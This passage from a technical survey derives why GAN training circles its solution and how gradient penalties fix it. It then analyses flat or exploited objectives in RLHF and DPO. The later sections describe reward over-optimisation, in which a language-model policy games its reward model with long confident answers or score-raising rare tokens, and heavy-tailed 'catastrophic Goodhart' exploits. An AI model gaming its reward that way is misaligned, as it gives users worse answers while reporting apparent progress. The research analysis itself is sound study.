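L = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

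The discriminator raises L and the generator lowers it. This f is the logistic loss of the original GAN, and its slope at zero is f′(0) = 1/2. The only solution is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator is on the data and the discriminator is flat. With very small training steps, the parameters move according to

dθ/dt = −f′(θψ)·ψ and dψ/dt = f′(θψ)·θ.

Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The generator is wrong, but the discriminator is flat, so at first only the discriminator changes. As ψ grows, it pushes θ down towards 0. When θ reaches 0, ψ is at its largest, so the generator overshoots and θ becomes negative. ψ then falls and eventually becomes negative too, which pushes θ back up, and the cycle repeats.

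The eigenvalues of the system near the solution show how fast it rotates and whether it gets any closer. Write a for f′(0). Close to the solution, dθ/dt = −aψ and dψ/dt = aθ, which corresponds to the matrix

[ 0, −a ; a, 0 ].

Its eigenvalues λ satisfy λ² + f′(0)² = 0, so λ = ±f′(0)i, or ±0.5i for the logistic loss. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the distance to the solution grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, so training circles the solution without getting closer. With the logistic loss, one lap takes 4π, or about 12.6, units of training time.

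An eigenvalue with zero real part is not enough to determine whether training converges, because the linear approximation leaves out small terms that might pull the parameters inwards. The exact equations for the Dirac-GAN rule out such a pull. The rate of change of θ² + ψ² is 2θ·(−f′ψ) + 2ψ·(f′θ) = 0, so the distance from the solution never changes.

Real training takes finite steps, which can move the networks further from the solution. If both networks update at once with learning rate h, each step near the solution multiplies the distance from it by about √(1 + h²/4). At h = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 3.5 over 1,000 steps. When the networks took turns, Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles instead. The non-saturating loss has the same eigenvalues, but it converges in the limit of tiny steps. The distance then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, so getting ten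 times closer takes about a hundred times as long.

The cause is that the objective is degenerate at θ = 0, where the real and generated data are identical and L equals 2f(0) for every ψ. L therefore doesn't favour the flat discriminator over a steep one, although a steep one will push the generator off the data again.

The circling depends on the data being concentrated at a point or on a thin surface. According to Mescheder and colleagues, Nagarajan and Kolter had proved that ordinary GAN training converges near the solution, under suitable assumptions, when both distributions have a density across the whole space. Images probably don't meet this condition. Nothing forces a discriminator trained on them to become flat in directions that lead away from the surface of realistic images.

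### Penalties centred on zero and on one

The remedy is to charge the discriminator for any slope at all. In the Dirac-GAN the discriminator's slope is ψ, so a *zero-centred* gradient penalty is (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets its strength. The discriminator's equation becomes dψ/dt = f′(θψ)·θ − γψ, and the matrix near the solution becomes

[ 0, −a ; a, −γ ].

The eigenvalues now satisfy λ² + γλ + a² = 0, which gives

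λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

Both have a negative real part for every positive γ, so training that starts near the solution converges to it if the learning rate is small enough. For the logistic loss, where f′(0)² = 0.25, the formula gives the following values. The last column is the time the distance eventually takes to halve, ignoring any oscillation.

| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour | Halving time |
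|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.50i | endless circling | never |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.50i | slow inward spiral | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 ± 0.43i | faster inward spiral | 2.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | direct approach | 1.4 |
| 2 | −0.13 and −1.87 | direct but slower | 5.2 |
| 10 | −0.03 and −9.97 | very slow | 27.7 |

The best value is γ = 2f′(0) = 1, the smallest value at which the rotation disappears. A heavier penalty flattens the discriminator while the generator is still away from the data, which removes signal the generator could have used. At γ = 10, training near the solution is about twenty times slower than at γ = 1.

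When the generator matches the data, the comparison between real and generated images is flat, so the regulariser alone determines the direction in which the discriminator changes. The gradient penalty pulls the discriminator's slope towards zero, which is correct at that point because the generator needs no further correction. The penalty adds no information about which images are realistic, but it makes the training signal fade as the generator reaches the solution, where the comparison alone would have left a misleading slope in place.

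For full-sized networks, Mescheder and colleagues defined two versions of the penalty. R1 is γ/2 times the average squared slope of the discriminator on real data, and R2 is the same quantity on generated data. They proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution, the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and some further technical conditions hold. On four simple two-dimensional datasets, both did slightly better than training without a penalty and than WGAN-GP. On larger image datasets, training without a penalty soon led to *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image, while R1 kept training stable.

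WGAN-GP's penalty behaves differently because it is centred on a slope of 1. In the Dirac-GAN it equals (γ/2)(|ψ| − 1)², which is lower at ψ = ±1 than at the solution, ψ = 0. The penalty pushes a slightly positive ψ towards 1 and a slightly negative ψ towards −1. With γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, ψ changes by about 0.1 at every step, however close the two parameters are to the solution, so they can't settle there.

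The proof assumes a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of critic updates per generator update. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged that WGAN-GP might converge if the critic were kept exactly optimal, and noted that the method had worked well in practice. Fedus and colleagues also found that penalties centred on 1 improved both the quality and the variety of images from non-saturating GANs. A penalty can evidently help for most of training and still prevent it from converging at the end.

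Thanh-Tung and colleagues pointed out that R1 and R2 act only at the data points, so the discriminator can still be steep between them. If a real and a generated image are 0.01 apart and the discriminator's outputs for them differ by 0.5, the slope must be at least 50 somewhere between them, even if it is zero at both ends. If the generator later produces an image in that gap, its large gradient can outweigh the rest of the batch and pull many other images towards the same real one, which can lead to mode collapse. They proposed a zero-centred gradient penalty along paths between generated and real images, and reported that it prevented mode collapse on synthetic and real datasets.

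### R3GAN and paired comparisons

By the 2020s, many GAN image generators combined R1 with a collection of practical tricks. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues set out to replace the tricks with a better loss. Their model, R3GAN, uses a *relativistic* loss, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2018. This loss pairs each generated image with a real one and depends only on the difference between their scores, like the win-probability curve for two essays. The classic loss scores real and generated images separately.

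The pairing is meant to prevent mode collapse. Under the classic loss, a single threshold may separate all real images from generated ones, and the generator can succeed by moving every image just past it, even if the images all end up alike. When the discriminator compares each generated image with particular real ones, it in effect keeps a boundary near every real image. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the relativistic loss has no bad local minima of this kind.

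That proof shows that a downhill path to the solution exists, but gradient descent may not follow it. In the Dirac-GAN, the real data point always has a score of zero, so the difference in scores is ψθ and the relativistic objective is f(ψθ). This is the classic objective minus a constant, so the gradients are the same and training circles the solution in the same way. Huang and colleagues concluded that the relativistic loss does not always converge without regularisation, and proved that with R1 or R2 it converges when training starts near the solution.

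They then trained small networks on StackedMNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations, or *modes*. They used a separate classifier to count how many modes the generator produced. They also measured the KL divergence of the generated modes from an even distribution, where lower is better.

| Loss | Penalties | Modes covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
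| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.93 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Classic | R1 only | training diverged | – |

Adding the R2 penalty made training stable under both losses. With R2 in place, pairing the images raised coverage from 693 modes to all 1,000.

The theory that R1 alone is enough applies only near the solution. At the start of training, the generated images are far from the real ones, so a penalty on real images has little effect on the discriminator's slope at the generated images, which is the slope that the generator follows. In the runs that failed with R1 alone, this slope exploded. Changing the strength of R1 between 0.1 and 100 did not stabilise the relativistic loss.

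This was one small demonstration, and in the same paper a stripped-down version of StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator, trained stably with R1 alone. Most of R3GAN's gain in image quality came from modernising the network rather than from the new loss. Huang and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance, a standard score for which lower is better, on a dataset of faces. The new loss improved the stripped-down model from 12.46 to 11.65, and modernising the network then brought it to 7.05, slightly better than the full StyleGAN2 at 7.52. They argue that the stable loss made the modernisation possible, which is plausible, but they did not train the modern network with the old loss for comparison.

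Other researchers have since used the relativistic loss with both penalties. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) approximates the penalties because calculating them exactly takes a lot of compute. *AgentGarten* (2026) calculates them exactly, but with less compute, by keeping most of the discriminator frozen.

*Adversarial Flow Models* also adds a small penalty that keeps the discriminator's scores centred. The relativistic loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged, and the scores can drift without limit. This is another degeneracy in the objective, but it doesn't harm the generator, whose gradient is the same wherever the scores are centred.

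## 2017 to 2025: Reward models that no longer separate a model's outputs

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers ask people to compare pairs of outputs, train a *reward model* to predict their choices, and then train a policy to earn high scores from it. The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps learning alongside the generator. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated RLHF in 2017, and it later became a common way to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions.

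The policy loses its signal if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write.

### From comparisons to a reward

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, set out the standard procedure. It starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. This model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. A *Bradley–Terry* reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂ and predicts that the person will pick the first with probability

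σ(r₁ − r₂) = e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

The curve is the same as for the two essays, with scores in place of quality. Training minimises −log σ(margin), where the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, as in the relativistic GAN loss.

This loss cannot record a tie. When two answers have equal scores, its slope has magnitude 0.5, so training still pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. If people choose at random between equally good answers, these pushes cancel out over many pairs, but if the labels follow a consistent rule, the reward model can learn a false distinction.

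*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives an example from a method that keeps updating the reward model on the policy's own answers. Two correct answers to the same question, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.719 and 7.469. The method treated the highest-scoring answer in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, so it widened the gap between these equivalent answers. The reward model could only do this by relying on wording. The paper's alternative compares each score with an anchor value, here 5.375, so both answers count as good.

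Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains on its scores with a KL penalty of weight β. In practice, developers subtract β(log π(y) − log π_ref(y)) from the score of each output y. (Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.)

### A model with two answers

A prompt with only two possible answers is enough to show how the reward and the penalty interact. The following calculation is a simplified illustration and does not come from the literature. Let the policy choose the better answer with probability p = σ(z), where z is its only parameter, and let the reference policy choose it with probability p₀ = σ(z₀). The better answer earns r more than the other. Apart from a constant, the objective is

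J = pr − β[p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

The slope of the KL divergence with respect to p is z − z₀, and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the gradient is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)[r − β(z − z₀)].

It is zero at the optimum, z = z₀ + r/β. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the better answer by e^(r/β). If p₀ = 0.2, r = 1 and β = 0.5, then z₀ is −1.39 and the optimum is at z = 0.61, or p ≈ 0.65. If the two answers have the same reward, r is zero and the penalty pulls the policy back to z₀.

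The next table gives the gradient for the same settings at several values of p.

| Probability of the better answer, p | p(1 − p) | Gradient from reward | Gradient from penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | −0.0296 | −0.0197 |
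| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.0005 | −0.0004 |

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks both parts of the gradient equally. At p = 0.9999 the policy is much further from the optimum than at p = 0.5, but the total gradient is about 180 times smaller. The KL penalty therefore moves the optimum away from the flat region but does not remove that region, so a policy that ends up there may take a very long time to leave.

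The optimum can also lie in the flat region. If the reference policy gives the better answer once in 10,000 attempts, the same r and β put the optimum at about 7 in 10,000, unless developers reset the reference policy during training. An entropy bonus of weight λ contributes −λz·p(1 − p) to the gradient, so it also shrinks when one answer dominates.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proved a similar result for policies with three possible outcomes: success, error, and a fallback that makes no progress on the task. As one outcome becomes nearly certain, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the combined probability of the other two. In the worst cases, training produced a policy that always used the fallback or one that never learned to use it.

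### Good answers that the policy almost never gives

In the two-answer model, the reward variance is r²p(1 − p). It is small if the policy nearly always gives the same answer or if the reward model scores the two answers almost equally. The bound that Razin and colleagues proved in 2023 covers both cases for any number of outputs. It limits the gradient by the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3.

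Three of the GRUE datasets, NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen, had many prompts for which rewards were low and varied little. NarrativeQA asks questions about a passage, and ToTTo asks for a one-sentence description of a table. The pretrained models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all their likely outputs received about the same low reward.

Reinforcement learning can make little progress on inputs with a small spread of rewards even when the gradient is exact, so sampling too few outputs is not the only cause of its failure. Razin and colleagues showed this with classification tasks that had few enough labels for them to calculate the gradient exactly. Supervised training on the correct labels quickly reached the maximum reward on all inputs in the same tasks. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least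 as fast as 1/σ², where σ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while the time supervised training needs grows no faster than log(1/σ).

The two-answer model explains this difference. Supervised training on the better answer maximises log p, whose gradient with respect to z is 1 − p, while the reward gradient is p(1 − p). At p = 0.0001, the supervised gradient is 0.9999 and the reward gradient is about 0.0001. The non-saturating GAN loss also maximises the logarithm of a probability. But supervised training works only if someone supplies the better answer, which the policy's own attempts did not contain.

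For NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues compared several remedies:

| Method | Average reward on training prompts |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rates | 0.012 to 0.053 |
| Higher temperatures | 0.044 to 0.077 |
| Entropy bonuses | 0.011 to 0.080 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

The entropy bonus did more harm as its weight increased, but even a short supervised phase helped a great deal. After supervised training on 1% of the inputs for 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised phase. These experiments used small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

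Entropy bonuses had looked more promising in small control tasks. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. Although the gradient was calculated exactly, about 25% of random starting policies ended up collecting the small reward. The objective was nearly flat around that solution, and worse policies lay between it and the better one. Adding an entropy bonus and gradually reducing it during training prevented any run from ending at the small reward. The bonus changed the objective so that many small changes to the poor policy now improved it. In simulated walking robots, more random policies also learned faster, but the benefits depended on the environment.

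The difference is probably due to the number of possible outputs. An agent with four moves per square soon reaches the larger reward if it moves more randomly. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) at every step, so most of the variety that randomness adds is useless text. Razin and colleagues also argued that, with so many possible outputs, the gradient from an entropy bonus is unlikely to point towards a higher reward.

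### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A policy that produces good and bad answers equally often can still learn slowly if the reward model gives them similar scores. Razin and colleagues proved in 2025 that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Dividing V by 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by ten. They showed that when V is small, the objective's higher derivatives are small as well as its initial gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

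Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. As noted above, a perfectly accurate model can make training arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues also proved that an almost completely inaccurate one can make training fast. Such a model might score one good answer much higher than the others, but rank those others in the wrong order. If the policy already produces the good answer sometimes, training quickly makes it more common. This second proof covers only simple policies with a separate parameter for every output.

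Accuracy matters more in *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "ground truth" in place of human judges. They trained five reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed version of the ground truth, which kept every answer in the same order but moved the scores closer together. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they measured these values for some of the models:

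| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64% |
| Trained on the existing dataset only | 0.314 | 59% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on each reward. The true reward rose much more slowly with the compressed ground truth than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model even worked better than the ground truth. Its advantage was temporary, because the true reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, with longer training on an imperfect reward model.

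After one pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative figure does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

A further test used publicly available reward models of up to 8 billion parameters with several policies, and the best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Reward variance includes variation caused by errors, so high variance does not guarantee a strong signal. Multiplying every reward by 10 would also raise the variance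 a hundredfold without adding information, so Razin and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale.

Conversely, *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a training step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This bound, too, applies to the measured reward, which may differ from the true reward.

The way developers combine scores can also reduce the variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) studied rewards based on *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a larger one scored them. Combining all the criteria into one number gave a reward variance of 0.10, lower than for any single group of criteria, such as instruction following (0.20). An answer that is strong on one criterion and weak on another can get the same total as an answer with the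 opposite profile. Two such answers may be equally good overall, so the lower variance is a loss only if the criteria ought to count separately.

Another option is to change the criteria as the policy improves. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes a system called DR Tulu whose rubrics evolve with the policy, so that the policy's answers continue to receive different scores. This resembles the evolving tests that Hillis used for sorting networks.

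### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with a flat objective because true quality stops improving in both. The reward model's score also stops rising on a flat objective, but it keeps rising during over-optimisation, so a developer who looks only at the score will think the model is still improving.

Lambert also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high scores on new prompts too, but the scores no longer reflect what users want. Typical examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

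To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices and optimised policies against the proxies. They measured how far each policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, followed different formulas for the two methods of optimisation:

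best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Here a describes the early gain and b describes how strongly errors later reduce it. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), so halving b would double both the safe distance and the highest score. Larger proxies had smaller values of b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also held for up to 60,000.

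Normally distributed error alone can't explain why true reward later declines. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy writes text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

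Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence from the initial policy, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. They also used an algorithm that already limits how far the policy moves in each update.

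Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model should help more, because it adds information about the outputs the policy now produces. If the policy covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gold score of bd log k. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how far a policy can safely move with a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward over the initial policy is at most

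s√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, s is the standard deviation of the true reward, and q is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is smaller than the logarithm, the limit on movement restricts the gain. If K is larger, the data restrict it, and allowing more movement only adds to the risk of over-optimisation. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, which is very slow.

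They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. The highest gold score closely followed √(log M), although for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train new policies, so they do not show whether reinforcement learning would reach the same gains.

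The KL penalty may also be less necessary when the reward model is cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with a pessimistic one, designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Policies trained with the ordinary model did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained with the pessimistic model did better without one. This suggests that the penalty was mainly making up for errors in the reward model, and that it restricted useful learning once those errors were smaller.

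### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits how much a policy changes overall, but if a few outputs have enormous scores, a tiny change may be enough to raise the average reward substantially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this possibility in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by modelling the reward as true utility plus an error. Extreme errors are rare if the error distribution is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

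If the initial policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the initial policy, some policy provably meets both. Such a policy can be constructed by raising the total probability of outputs with rewards above some large number t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/P), where P is the probability that the initial policy produces such an output. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

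For example, suppose that P = 1/t³. The policy can raise the average reward by more than 1 by assigning a total probability of 0.001 to outputs with rewards above 1,000, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. It can raise the average by more than 100 by assigning a probability of 0.0001 to outputs with rewards above one million, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.003. If P fell exponentially, as e^(−t), even a gain of about 1 would require a KL divergence of nearly 1, however large t was.

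In both heavy-tailed examples, the policy behaves normally at least 99.9% of the time, so its average utility hardly changes if utility is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, because the measured reward can grow without limit while utility stays near its starting level. But when utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, the optimal policy's utility increases without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker, provided that utility has no upper bound.

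"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked approximately normal. An automated search also found token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The large reward gain for little KL divergence that the theorem describes was therefore not available through this sequence.

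This evidence is reassuring but incomplete. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, and the search covered only a small part of the possible texts. A light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training will find them. Any reward with an upper bound prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but capping the reward can create new errors if extreme outcomes matter, as in financial trading.

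If the errors are light-tailed, the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and utility are not independent. The features of an answer that mislead the reward model may also make the answer worse, and a KL penalty does not separate these two effects.

Replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence can close the gap in the theory. Rényi divergence puts more weight on outputs whose probability has increased greatly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the average reward. A policy then can't gain unlimited reward from a few extreme outputs, though it can still exploit ordinary errors.

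### An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus does not require developers to keep a second model in memory, but it treats unusual outputs very differently. Suppose an output has a log-probability of −20 under the current policy and −100 under the reference policy, which suggests that the policy has drifted towards strange text. The KL penalty subtracts 80β from the output's reward. An entropy bonus of weight λ adds 20λ, the same amount it would add for an ordinary output with a log-probability of −20 under both policies.

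Çağatan and Akgün compared the two by training Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise online posts. They used an entropy bonus divided by output length. Another language model judged how often the summaries were better than human-written ones.

At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, the smaller model over-optimised with every entropy bonus tested. At a tenth of that rate, the better runs won 50% to 55% of comparisons, compared with 30% to 35% before reinforcement learning. But a run with no bonus also won about 50%, so most of the improvement probably came from the reward and the lower learning rate.

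Without a KL penalty, the larger model over-optimised in every run, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the penalty. None of these runs improved on the starting model. Tightening the algorithm's own limit on how much each update can change the policy did not help either.

Over-optimised runs tended to have rising entropy, while successful runs had falling or stable entropy. Çağatan and Akgün concluded that an entropy bonus may make over-optimisation worse. The correlation alone can't establish that, because entropy could rise as a result of the policy starting to write strange text. They also tried penalising entropy, which prevented over-optimisation in the smaller model. In the larger model, the penalty was either so strong that learning stalled or too weak to prevent over-optimisation.

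The weight of the KL penalty had to be tuned separately for each model. Of two runs that differed only in this weight, one produced good summaries and the other over-optimised. The final KL divergence did not reliably show whether a model had collapsed. Without the penalty, the two models drifted almost equally far from their starting points, but only the larger one collapsed.

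## 2023 to 2026: Preference pairs with a certain winner or no real difference

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on people's choices between pairs of answers. It is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute because it uses no reinforcement learning and replaces the reward model's scores with the policy's own probabilities.

The derivation starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

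r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Let y_w be the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and

h = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

This *log-ratio gap* measures how much more training has raised the preferred answer than the rejected one. The margin is βh, the loss is −log σ(βh), and the gradient of the loss is

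−β · σ(−βh) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

The weight σ(−βh) falls from 0.5 to 0.007 as the margin βh rises from 0 to 5, so a pair has little influence once the preferred answer is far ahead (saturation). The gradient also vanishes at any margin if the two answers are so alike that their terms in the gradient cancel (a form of parity).

### Why β does not stop the margin from growing

Suppose that people prefer one of two answers with probability p. The average DPO loss is lowest when σ(βh) = p, so the best gap is

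h = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.99, the best gap is 46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference, as a KL penalty should. But at p = 1 the logarithm is infinite, so the best gap is infinite for every β.

Azar and colleagues first made this argument, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) developed it. In RLHF, β weighs the KL penalty against rewards that are usually finite. DPO infers the rewards from people's choices, and only an infinite difference in reward can fully explain a choice that never varies. That difference remains infinite when divided by a larger β.

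Unanimous preferences are common because many datasets contain only one verdict per pair, so the winner has a perfect record even if a larger group would have split 60 to 40. Fisch and colleagues proved that the gap tends to infinity for every pair and every positive β, provided that no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. Language models share parameters between answers, but they have billions of parameters and comparatively few pairs to fit, so the assumption of separate parameters is less artificial than it looks.

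β does affect how long this takes. In a simplified calculation where training changes h directly in very small steps, h grows at the rate βσ(−βh). With β = 0.1, the gap reaches 50 after about 15,000 units of time and 100 after about 2.2 million. Doubling β to 0.2 makes it take 36 times as long to reach 50, but the gap still has no upper limit. In practice, the decision to stop training limits the gap as much as β does.

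Fisch and colleagues showed that a policy reaches the lowest possible loss in this setting if it gives every rejected answer zero probability and every preferred answer any probability above zero. The objective is degenerate because many policies meet this condition, including some that give nearly all their probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

### A loss with a finite target

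Azar and colleagues proposed *identity preference optimisation* (IPO) as a remedy. Its loss for each pair is

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ plays the role of β. With τ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 5, where the policy has multiplied the reference model's odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. If people's verdicts vary, the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2τ).

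| Chance p that people prefer the answer | Best gap, DPO with β = 0.1 | Best gap, DPO with β = 1 | Best gap, IPO with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 5 |

Suppose β = 0.1 and the gap has already reached 50. DPO's weight is about 0.007, but its loss still falls as the gap widens. IPO's loss is (50 − 5)² = 2,025, and its gradient pushes the gap back towards 5.

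A finite target doesn't guarantee better answers, though. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Mistral-7B after one, two and three rounds of training with IPO and with DPO, where a small preference model judged fresh answers in every round. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Length control corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The model scored 17.1% before this training. It scored 23.8%, 21.1% and 20.1% in successive rounds with IPO, and 23.8%, 24.2% and 22.3% with DPO. The IPO model's answers also grew 63% longer between the first round and the third. IPO limits how far a verdict can move the policy, but mistaken verdicts still move it in the wrong direction.

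Fisch and colleagues brought back the reward model. They trained the policy so that βh matched the difference between the two answers' scores, which is finite. A more cautious version used a family of reward models and optimised for the worst case among them. Both performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data, and the cautious version in particular did much better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

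### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while the policy becomes less likely to give the preferred answer. If the log-probability of the preferred answer drops from −50 to −60 and that of the rejected answer drops from −50 to −90, the gap grows by 30 and the loss falls, even though the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely.

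*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) explains why the rejected answer tends to dominate. Suppose the preferred answer has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the first by 0.05 adds 0.12 to the gap between their log-probabilities, while lowering the second by 0.05 adds 0.69. The difference grows as the rejected answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends on the logarithm of its probability.

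This alone would not make the preferred answer less likely. But the two answers often share many tokens, and lowering the probability of the rejected answer can then lower that of the preferred one too, according to an analysis cited in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

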